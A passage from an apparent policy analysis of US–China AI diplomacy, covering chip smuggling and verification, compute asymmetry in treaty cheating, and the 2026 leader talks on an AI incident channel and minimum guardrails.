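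Smuggling makes a deal harder to verify, because neither government may know where all the smuggled chips in China are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that their AI chips remain in authorised places. Its supporters want to stop smuggling, but the same records would also help to verify a deal. They would cover chips that the United States had sold openly to China much better than smuggled chips, so verification would be hardest if export controls were strict but poorly enforced.

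The compute edge also makes American cheating more dangerous to China than Chinese cheating is to the United States. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute and each country hides a tenth of its own. The hidden American compute would equal everything China has, while the hidden Chinese compute would equal one hundredth of the American total. In the growth model used earlier, with λ at 0.5, that Chinese project would progress about a tenth as fast as American labs working at full speed. Washington could therefore sign a deal with fairly weak inspections, while Beijing would need very thorough ones. Chip controls thus make a deal safer for the United States but riskier for China, unless American labs open themselves to inspection.

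### The 2026 talks

The two governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026 without agreeing to slow it. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks for the leaders to address. Officials discussed AI again in September during economic and trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Reuters, the American side had suggested asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

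Xi then visited the White House. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

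At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not what it means. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the promise Xi and President Biden made in Lima in November 2024, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes as covering only the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

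The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, which give a rough standard for judging the year's progress. The governments have produced the first, an emergency channel, and part of another, a regular working group. They have not published a shared definition of a genuine security threat, which was Chinese state television's other condition for serious talks. They also have not committed to publishing safety research, though Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The centre also wanted a joint statement from the two presidents about losing control of AI and pacing its development, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

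Even the incident channel remains vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. This makes it harder for Washington to blame the lack of a pause on China alone. But Xi has called for human control of AI only in general terms and has not publicly offered to slow Chinese labs, so Bessent could still be right about what China would do.

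Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, but the two leaders still agreed on guardrails. Controls evidently don't rule out cooperation that requires little of either side. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. No public account of the 2026 talks mentions either side offering to trade a change in chip controls for a limit on AI development.
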